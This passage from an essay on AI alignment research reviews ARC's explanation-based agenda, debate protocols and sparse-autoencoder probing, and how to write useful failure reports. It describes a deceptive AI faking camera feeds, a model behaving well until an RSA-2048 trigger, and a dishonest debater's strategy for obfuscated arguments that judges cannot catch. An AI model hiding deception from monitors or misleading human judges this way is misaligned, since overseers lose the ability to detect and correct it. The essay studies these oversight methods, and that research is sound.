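These explanations would be far too large for people to read, so ARC planned to write them in a new formal language that a computer program could use. It modeled them on the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. But a whole number near n is prime with a probability of about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with a probability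 of about 1/(ln n)². The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians generally find such arguments convincing, although the assumption of independence is only a reasonable guess.

ARC's central conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, is that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation of this kind that is not much longer than the statement itself. A neural network is a mathematical object, so the principle should also cover statements about what a network does. ARC hoped to find the explanation during training, using a second search that would build it up piece by piece, guided by a score for its quality. If explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it, this search would add only a manageable percentage to the compute needed for training.

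Matolcsi found the principle dubious even within mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture is that certain square grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everybody had missed a simple explanation. He considered this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

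ARC planned two uses for its explanations. Matolcsi describes the first in his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and throughout training the cameras show the diamond in its place. ARC would find an explanation for why the cameras show it, and in a carefully chosen set of training examples that explanation would always depend on the diamond really being there. If the system later steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, they still show the diamond, but for a different reason. A program that compares the network's internal activity with the usual explanation should detect the mismatch and raise an alarm.

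The second use is low probability estimation, the topic of his third post, *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose developers can afford to test a model on 10,000 inputs and see no catastrophe. They cannot tell whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and the difference matters if the model will handle billions of requests. In *Low probability estimation in language models*, ARC's researchers define the task as estimating

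Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

where M is the model, D is the distribution of inputs, and C is a check that returns 1 when an output has the property in question, such as being catastrophic. ARC hoped to calculate this probability from an explanation of the model, including for catastrophes that never appeared in a test.

### Matolcsi's objections

He worried most about what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie outside the network, in an election and the politics of the time, so anyone explaining GPT-2 has to accept the connection as a brute fact about the training data. But once ARC allows some facts to go unexplained, it has to decide which. "The model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" is also a regularity that people observe in tests. Simply accepting it would make the explanation useless,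 because the same regularity holds for a model that is only pretending.

ARC did not plan to separate the two sharply. Its scoring rule would reflect how much each fact mattered, and the search would explain the easiest and most important facts first, until it had used up its computing budget. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to make this work. He imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory to connect them. Most people would prefer an explanation that derived both facts from gravity. If the scoring rule also favored such explanations, the search might end up working out Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and the budget could run out before the search reached anything to do with deception.

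He noticed that colleagues often put off difficult questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities. Over time he came to suspect that these questions were central to the agenda and that the team was avoiding them because nobody could make progress. Only an insider could have reported this, and it may be more useful to other researchers than any single objection, because they can use it to decide where to look first.

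Matolcsi also objected to each of the planned uses. He expected anomaly detection to produce false alarms. For example, if a robber sent a swarm of microscopic robots after the diamond and the AI system defeated them with its own swarm, the diamond would be safe for a reason that never came up in training. His colleagues agreed that a case like this could set off the alarm, but thought it would take something outlandish. Matolcsi thought an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough. He was not sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm or any idea what one would look like.

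ARC's proposed remedy relied on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If a system has faked two camera feeds and somebody undoes one of the fakes, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. Partly removing honest protection should not make the cameras disagree. Matolcsi gave a counterexample in which the robber is also trying to fake the feeds and an honest system defends every camera. If half of its defence is removed, the cameras disagree just as they would if the system itself had tampered with them. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution. Readers can check this counterexample without trusting Matolcsi, but they can't check his general pessimism that way.

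He used one of Christiano's own examples against low probability estimation. A deceptive system might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that nobody can yet factor. Those factors have an astronomically small probability under any set of test inputs developers can construct today, so the estimated risk would be too small to affect training. ARC accepted this problem too, and hoped that more sophisticated versions of the method would solve it.

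Matolcsi was more worried that low probability estimation might not work at all. The experiments used small language models of one to four layers (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). ARC's method did worse on them than importance sampling, a standard technique that tests more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. Matolcsi liked the paper but counted it as a negative result for ARC's methods. The result is limited because it came from a first and very simple attempt, but it is the only one of his objections based on a measurement.

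Most of his other concerns were about how far the plan was from anything that existed. He used to compare the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another paved the road in New York. He put the chance that the ambitious agenda would work at about 0%, whereas his colleagues, as he understood them, usually said 10–20%. In a footnote he admitted he was nervous about his figure, but wrote that with so much at stake, raising it merely out of fear of overconfidence would have meant he had to keep working at ARC. The number therefore partly reflects a decision about his own career and is not a careful forecast for others to rely on.

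ARC often answered his objections by saying that an explanation needed to capture only as much as the model, or its training process, "knows". In the third post he began to explain this idea, then broke off and admitted that he was repeating half-remembered words. After a year of trying, he still could not say what it meant. His posts do not establish whether the idea was confused or he had failed to understand a sound one.

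Matolcsi still thought the ARC team was very capable and might well come across a useful technique along the way. He wanted others to judge any such results by the usual standards of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. He also named a result that would change his mind, which Taylor had not done. If ARC found one method that could explain several different networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and would have some hope that it could extend to realistic models.

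### What ARC conceded

ARC supported Matolcsi while he wrote the posts, although he had become sceptical enough to leave. It presented the posts on its blog and recommended them to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans.

One ARC researcher replied that the posts described the plan and the usual objections well. Speaking personally, the researcher defended a more limited aim, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's workings would be, and saw anomaly detection and low probability estimation as test cases that ARC could revise. The researcher agreed that the project seemed daunting and said ARC's priority should be to identify specific points of disagreement and test them.

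Matolcsi answered that the limited aim did not avoid his main objection. He asked for an example of a goal that would lead to many applications without having to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing the question with others, the researcher told Matolcsi he was "basically right". The researcher explained that any model realistic enough to pose an alignment problem will have learned from real-world data, so ARC could not avoid the issue. They had found only one exception, estimating the probability of a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs, and did not find it especially compelling.

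The researcher had conceded that the problem was unavoidable, but not that it could not be solved. The researcher thought empirical regularities were no harder than the rest of the agenda and would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation. Still, the exchange changed the researcher's priorities, and it now seemed worthwhile to work on both problems in parallel, at least to some extent.

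Another reply was that the problem might solve itself. Ordinary training already separates facts worth memorising from facts worth deriving, without anyone writing a rule for it, and a well-designed score for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because ordinary training only has to produce a model that performs well, which a scheming model can do. ARC's search would have to explain the scheming, which does not improve performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect performance either. Neither side had an algorithm to offer, so the argument ended there.

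### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a narrower goal. It wanted to estimate a network's average output by examining the network's structure, and to do this at least as well as running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which announced the change, claims the fastest theoretical progress its author had seen since 2022. It also acknowledges that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

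An example in the report shows why structure could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by sampling outputs alone would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

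ARC calls its new conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with parameters θ. If developers average its output over 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. In its first and simplest version, the principle says that for every type of network there is an estimator G that can do as well in about the same time, provided it receives a suitable explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ:

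(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it may never assume that unchecked inputs resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a simple argument suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it can count only the inputs it has checked. This caution is the goal, since a deceptive model also behaves well on every input that anyone checks.

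In the first version, π could contain the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The new goal is still partly conceptual because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, although ARC considers its working sense of the word clear enough to guide research. But anyone can measure whether a given algorithm is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, and the goals Matolcsi had criticised had no comparable test.

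ARC's first successes were on mathematical problems with random components, such as estimating what fraction of space satisfies a set of randomly chosen constraints. It later explained its general approach to such problems in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. The main result so far concerns neural networks with random weights. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), for a simple layered network of width n and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer in practice because ARC had not tuned it for real hardware, and the theoretical advantage requires the network to be wide enough for its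 depth.

The larger limitation is that these networks are untrained. Their weights are random, so they cannot have learned the connection between "Barack" and "Obama", let alone a plan to deceive anyone. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. Its algorithm does not yet work on trained networks, where patterns that it can safely ignore before training can become important. The result therefore falls short of what Matolcsi said would change his mind. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack a full interpretation, so the difficulty begins at a very small scale.

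ARC has at least made it easy for others to check and improve on its work. It published the code for the random networks, and in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* it offered at least $100,000 in prizes to people who could beat its algorithms.

### How much of the criticism is out of date?

In 2026 the ARC researcher Mike Winer published a new account of the agenda, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He wrote that Matolcsi's posts and ARC's own earlier overview came out before most of the recent progress and left out much of what ARC now considered central. He was speaking for himself, not for ARC.

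Winer, however, was at least as blunt as Matolcsi about anomaly detection. He wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and he did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold, and he listed it as an optional part of the plan. Matolcsi's complaint that ARC had no algorithm for anomaly detection was still accurate, but the agenda now depended less on that work.

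Winer also described a gap in ARC's plan for trained networks, which is to detect structure as training creates it and pass this on to the estimator. He wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag", but he set no deadline.

ARC has changed its position most on empirical regularities. Somebody who had returned to ARC wrote a reply to Matolcsi's first post in 2026, using chess as an example. In 2025 ARC had imagined treating some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities that needed no explanation. The writer conceded that this was a dangerous step, because the claim that a model tells the truth might then go unexplained too. ARC now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system. If a chess program wins far less often after losing its queen, ARC should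 be able to calculate the drop more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Only facts about data from the outside world, such as the name that follows "Barack", may be learned by observation.

This also gives ARC a way to separate harmless regularities from dangerous ones without defining a boundary between them. The search should prefer simple facts about the world. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up very little of a model, but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would have to derive it from something else. The 2026 plan also no longer divides a limited budget among competing facts, which Matolcsi had thought nobody knew how to do. ARC would instead look for a single explanation about as large as the network, and the estimator would use its own computing time to handle unimportant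 details.

If ARC can carry it out, this plan answers much of the original objection. It also requires more than the old plan did, as acknowledged in the reply. The difficulty now comes earlier, when ARC has to explain trained networks completely. Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world data, though he now saw the work as a series of limited technical questions. Matolcsi, the critic who knew the old plan best, has not judged the new one, saying he was no longer close enough to the research to discuss it.

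Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and gave his odds on its research in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts the chance that people can find such explanations for neural networks, without much more effort than it took to train them, at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The post is also a recruitment notice, so he had a reason to sound hopeful, but even his 10% estimate is consistent with the doubts of people who leave.

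He added that ARC was now making a "falsifiable technical bet" and that, if the bet fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. He did not say which result would persuade him to stop, but outsiders can check in 2027 whether ARC's estimators beat sampling on trained networks.

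## What must a failure report contain to be useful to others?

A failure report is useful when it helps a reader make a better decision. That reader is usually a researcher considering similar work or a funder with an application for it. Its contents should therefore depend on what these people have to decide.

### What a reader needs to know

Suppose a researcher wants to work on measures of impact, and hears that another group spent two years on them and stopped. She needs answers to seven questions:

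1. Which claim was the group testing? "We can penalise side effects" is a much broader claim than "we can penalise side effects by comparing the world with and without the system's action", and she may care about only one of them.
2. What did they try? If she doesn't know, she may do it all again.
3. Where did it break? She can check a counterexample for herself, or look for a way round a step that nobody could complete.
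4. What do they think the cause was, and what is their evidence? The answer affects whether anyone should try again.
5. What is the scope of the failure? It may cover one measure, one method or the whole approach.
6. What survives? A definition or a piece of software may be worth taking over even if the plan is not.
7. What would justify trying again? The answer might be a new theorem, a cheaper experiment or a later forecast for advanced AI.

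The first question is much easier to answer if the group wrote down its claims at the start. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided an early version of the agenda into three challenges: defining an explanation formally, finding explanations of important behaviours, and checking whether an instance of a behaviour happens "because of" a given explanation. It named the second as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to think it could be done, and forecast significant progress on the other two within six months. By 2026 ARC had mostly paused its work on anomaly detection, which depends on the third challenge. A reader with both documents can see that one of the supposedly easier challenges was also in trouble.

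### Three reports compared

The table applies the seven questions to MIRI's 2020 statement, Jessica Taylor's 2017 post and David Matolcsi's 2025 sequence.

| | MIRI | *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* | *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | Alignable AI can have new foundations that do without gradient descent | Eight problems about advanced machine learning are solvable | A program can find an explanation for whatever a network does, at a modest extra cost in training |
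| What they tried | Broad aims only | Some ideas on ambiguity identification, with links | Small networks on simple tasks, and plans for two uses |
| Where it broke | No details | One probable dead end, without the obstacle | Several named obstacles, some with counterexamples |
| Suspected cause | Three candidates and no choice among them | She chose problems for their importance, and the concepts were confused | Nobody knows how to decide which facts need explaining |
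| Scope | The 2017 directions | The 2016 agenda, with doubts about every other agenda | The ambitious plan, but not its by-products |
| What survives | Some hope in an unpublished theory | The list of problems, as an introduction | Techniques that may turn up along the way |
| What would justify trying again | Finding and correcting a mistake in the approach | New concepts, so that researchers can pick the right problems to formalise | One method that explains several networks trained on different tasks |
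| What a reader can do | Learn where MIRI's leaders will spend their time | Choose problems by a different rule | Attack an obstacle or dispute a counterexample |

MIRI's statement was most useful to its donors and staff. They learned from it that the leaders were looking for new plans, one of which might carry forward insights from the 2017 directions "in a different form". Researchers elsewhere could neither avoid the mistake nor try to correct it, because they did not know what MIRI had done.

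Taylor's post is also useful to anyone drawing up a list of problems. They can drop any problem they don't strongly expect to have a solution, even if they think it is important.

Matolcsi's sequence makes specific points that readers can answer. One that drew a reply concerns what his colleagues called teleological explanations. If somebody asks why a shop has food every morning, a sensible answer is that it employs competent people to stock the shelves. Any short explanation of how an AI system guards a diamond will include steps like this. But "the system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true both of an honest guard and of one that has faked the pictures. Matolcsi did not know how much of this reasoning an explanation could safely include, particularly if the system built another AI or hired people to help.

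The researcher who returned to ARC quoted this passage in the 2026 reply and agreed with it. They added that ARC aims only to align systems of the current kind, and that its methods do not guarantee the alignment of an AI system built by another AI system. ARC was claiming less than a reader might have assumed. The researcher also described ARC's recent answers to Matolcsi as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" than those of 2025, and expected this to help ARC succeed or fail faster.

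Matolcsi also said how much different results would change his view. ARC had been studying small networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list. If ARC managed to explain only networks doing a single task like that, he would be impressed but would want to examine the method before changing his mind about the larger plan.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Matolcsi's posts are too recent to show what a precise report can lead to over several years. Research on debate provides a better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

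The hope was that the human would need to examine only a tiny part of a long argument. Suppose one system has written a large program and the other claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes one step of the trace, and after a few more exchanges they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate could in principle settle problems far beyond the judge's own ability, but they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

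*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the debaters. Dishonest players avoided precise answers, or used a vague word early on and chose its meaning later. The team changed the rules to stop such tricks. For example, the new rules save a copy of each debater at every statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant by a vague word, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since moved to. But the team had no fix for what it called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

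RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody can factor, gives a simple example. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. The honest debater says it has smaller factors, and the dishonest one says it has none. A number that is not prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater splits the numbers up to that point into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. She guesses, her opponent splits that half in two, and she has to guess again. After twenty rounds, the chance that all her guesses were right is about one in a million, and roughly a thousand rounds remain before the judge has a single number to check.

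Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones to the judge. The honest debater defends her quick test with a long proof that it works, and her opponent replies that one of the steps must be wrong, though he can't say which. In both cases, one side says a long argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake, and almost any step the judge checks will turn out to be correct.

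Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that her proof is a much easier problem than factoring RSA-2048, so that her opponent's failure to find a mistake in it counts in her favour. They worried more about ordinary physics questions involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build this kind of argument for every physics question they had studied.

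They also published the debater's strategy. She picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. Either she ends up defending something true, or she collects so many substantial false assumptions that she can prove nearly anything from them. Since she never checks which assumptions are false, she can't reveal the flaw.

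The post answers nearly all of the seven questions. It tests the claim that debate could verify anything a model knows if there is an argument for it whose every step a person can follow, even if the whole argument is far too long to read. The recipe and the physics examples show where this failed. Barnes and Christiano suspected that the cause was the earlier theorems' assumption that debaters had unlimited computing power. They now thought that, with limited debaters, the judge could trust only conclusions that the debaters had enough computing power to verify in full. They said that the problem might also limit iterated amplification, a related proposal, and they named two sorts of argument that debate could still handle: those small enough for a random search to find a flaw, and those robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. They suggested looking for a restricted class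 of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate mistakes as one way forward.

### How prover-estimator debate answers it

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a first answer, which avoided the problem by giving up the step-by-step search. In their protocol, the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

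*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the search and changed what each debater has to do. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find a mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down further, and they continue until they reach something a human can judge.

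Alice earns money, so to speak, by catching Bob in an inconsistency. If the rounds count down from d to 0, her reward in round k is

ρ⁻ᵏ · a · (v − p)

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is the probability that Bob gave the current claim in the previous round. To obtain v, the protocol draws answers to the new subclaims at random from Bob's latest probabilities, and v is 1 if the current claim follows from those answers and 0 if it does not. Alice sets a to +1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if it seems about right. In the last round the human's verdict replaces v. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and because of it the stakes rise from round to round.

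Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives the main claim no chance of being true, but each subclaim a 90% chance. Alice picks one subclaim and splits it into ten more, hiding any flaw in the same way, so Bob gives each of the new ones a 99% chance. Alice says that 99% is too low and chooses one of them for a human to check. She gains 0.01 if it is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false, so her average gain is zero.

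Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that Bob can do this in general. For any strategy Alice follows, some Bob can give probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the true ones. She can then earn only a small reward, which the protocol gives at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate. She has to give correct answers to earn it regularly.

An honest Alice must also be able to win. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, she follows his largest error downwards. Eventually he must either contradict an earlier figure or face the human's judgment. Later rounds count for more, so she recovers whatever she lost earlier.

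### What the result assumes

An honest Alice can lose if Bob can spread one large error over many small ones. In a proof with ten essential steps, Bob can lower the probability of each step by 10% and bring the probability of the conclusion down to zero, even though each of his figures is close to the truth. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if the answer to each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε. The ten-step proof has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, errors would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable ones before the majority changed, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

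Stability also determines how much training is needed. Getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of levels. With five levels and ten subclaims at each, Bob finds a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates if he picks subclaims at random. With ρ = 2, this improves to about once in 32 debates, but with ρ = 10 it is no better than picking at random.

For nearly all questions, Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim in her own argument. Bob needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only when she splits each claim into very few parts. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. It establishes that a suitable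 Bob exists, but doesn't show whether training would find one.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since a dishonest prover still can't win. But an honest prover may know only unstable arguments for a true claim, and many mathematical proofs are unstable. They suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and keep debate for looser evidence. They don't know whether another protocol could do without stability, or which real questions have stable arguments. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about any particular one. They also leave open how to handle systematic errors by the human judge and debaters who hide information in their choice of subclaims. They offer advice for experiments with language models but report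 none.

In July 2026 a new version of the paper appeared with three more authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun. According to a footnote, they had found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which was wrong because of how it defined stability. The first definition used the probability that one subclaim is true given the others, and the new one uses the probability of each subclaim separately. The three could find and fix the error because the paper had stated the definition and the theorem exactly.

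The 2020 report deserves only part of the credit for this progress. Irving had helped invent debate, raised the general worry years before, and commented on drafts of the report, so he would have known about the problem anyway. Barnes and Christiano said their new finding was that people can routinely build such arguments in ordinary language. But they also said that debate should still work for arguments that would fail only if they contained many flaws. Five years later, the stability condition expressed that idea mathematically, and people who had taken no part in the original experiments were correcting it.

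### A test that an experimental agenda could fail

Researchers on an experimental agenda can often tell much more directly that it is in trouble. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a technique the team had put a lot of work into. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item, called a latent, would correspond to a concept the model uses. The team had no list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. It reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already help with some ordinary one.

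The task was to recognise harmful requests, including some that came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get a model to comply. The researchers compared the usual method, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity), with classifiers that could use only a few latents. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, from different sources and with different jailbreaks. They predicted that the classifiers using latents would do better on the unfamiliar examples, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

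The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data, where 1.0 means it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. A classifier with a single latent could not fit the training data. With about twenty latents, it did well on familiar data but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar data. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. This probe scored at most 0.003 lower than the original probe on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower with the retrained autoencoder, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

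The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, but said that this result alone would not have been enough and that it was also relying on other negative results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had looked for advantages on a wide range of data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that simpler methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising early results repeatedly "tricked" them until they found a stronger method to compare with. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two are not fully independent.

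Smith and colleagues were no surer of the cause than Nate Soares had been in 2020. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may learn the right concepts badly or miss some. But they published what they knew about each possibility, and later work has tested one of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

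The team also made the scope of its conclusion clear. It did not call sparse autoencoders useless, and gave an example of their value. One latent responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They would consider returning to the subject if someone made significant progress on its main problems.

A LessWrong moderator curated the report, partly because it gave negative results and partly because the team seemed to have changed their minds by about the right amount. Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, replied that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's workings did need to revise their views a lot, but that he had only ever treated the technique as an elaborate way of sorting a model's activity into groups. Another reader thought the test was unfair because a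 linear probe looks for a concept that people have defined, while a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the model's own concepts, which may be slightly different. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. The team itself was no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten a linear probe.

Even so, the argument was about a measurement. The team could take that measurement because it had a working tool, a rival method, and a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. A conceptual agenda often has none of these. Its supporters may also reject the premise that an idea that will matter later should already be useful, as John Wentworth does when he compares early work on agency to improving gliders.

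Even when outsiders run an experiment, a negative result may not count against the agenda. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested several anomaly detectors and found that none worked across all models and tasks. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to use those detectors where the stakes are high, but ARC had no algorithm of its own for them to test, so its supporters can reply that the right detector does not exist yet. When a conceptual agenda has produced nothing that outsiders can test, often only the people who worked on it can say where it failed.

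### The time it takes to write one

Researchers who have just given up on something usually want to move on. If they believe that advanced AI is close, a few months spent explaining a dead end is time they can't spend on a better idea. MIRI reasoned this way about rescuing its 2017 projects, and the same argument applies to writing them up.

The argument for writing a report weakens as the report gets longer. Suppose that without a report, another researcher would spend six months repeating the work. A note that takes two weeks to write saves as much time as it takes, on average, if it has a one in thirteen chance of preventing this. A full paper that takes three months needs a one in two chance, and few reports on failed projects would have that good a chance. These figures treat everyone's time as equally valuable, but a researcher with an unusually good new idea could reasonably decline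 to write even the note.

The DeepMind team published something close to a note, a collection of results it called "snippets" that did not seem suitable for a paper. The post still contains two reminders marked "TODO", but nobody seems to have thought less of it for that.

Matolcsi's experience suggests that delaying a report makes it worse. By the time he wrote his posts, his memory was fading and the research was continuing without him. He warned readers that he had probably misrepresented some things, and apologised for his part in how little ARC had told the public about its agenda.

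A researcher who has only an afternoon to write a report should describe where the work failed, including the counterexample or missing step, and add a sentence on how much of the agenda depends on that part. Readers can often work out the original claim from earlier publications, and may have their own opinions about the cause. But if nobody writes down the obstacle, others may have to spend as long finding it again.

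## How much should one reported failure lower confidence in an approach?

A researcher who reads that a group has given up on an approach can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much to lower her own confidence in it. She needs her earlier estimate of the chance that the approach is sound, meaning that some team could eventually make it work, and an estimate of the chance that this attempt would have succeeded if the approach is sound.

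### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 approaches are sound and that one team works on each of the 100. If a serious attempt succeeds half the time on a sound approach, ten teams succeed and 90 fail, and ten of those 90 were working on something sound. A reader who hears that an approach failed should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is sound from 20% to about 11%. If an attempt on a sound approach would succeed only one time in ten, two teams succeed and 98 fail. Eighteen of the 98 had a sound approach, so the estimate falls only to about 18%.

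In general, if p is the earlier chance that the approach is sound and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds on a sound approach, the chance after a failure is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The size of the update depends on s, which readers can't learn from a terse report. Nate Soares suggested three causes in 2020: bad implementation, a difficult domain and a flawed theory. The first two mean that s was small, and only a flawed theory counts directly against the approach. A reader who thinks s was equally likely to be 50% or 10% ends up with about 15% confidence in the approach.

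Success also has to come in time to matter, so MIRI's complaint that its research was too slow is mostly a claim that s was small. When s is small, even a sound approach will probably fail, so one failure is only weak evidence against it. The approach may still be a poor investment. With s at one in ten, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is 2% before anyone has tried and 1.8% after the first failure. A funder who considers these odds too low should also have declined the first attempt.

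### How people read MIRI's retreat

MIRI set out and promoted the agent foundations agenda, then in effect declared defeat. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on infra-Bayesianism MIRI had supported, wrote that many people took this to mean that any approach of that kind was doomed. She thinks they updated far too much. In her view, MIRI had made important progress but could have done much more, and she blamed an echo chamber, too much deference to the founders' way of thinking, poor organisation and neglect of existing research.

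When somebody asked her which research MIRI had neglected, she named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, all established fields with tools for analysing systems that learn or act. In the terms of the example, she was arguing that s was small and would be larger for a team with better tools.

At least one of Kosoy's criticisms of MIRI predates the failure it is meant to explain. She pointed out that outside reviewers had already complained that MIRI preferred to invent things itself, in reviews that Open Philanthropy had put online by 2017. This matters because anyone can find faults in an organisation after it fails, and Kosoy has a mathematical programme of her own that competes for the same researchers.

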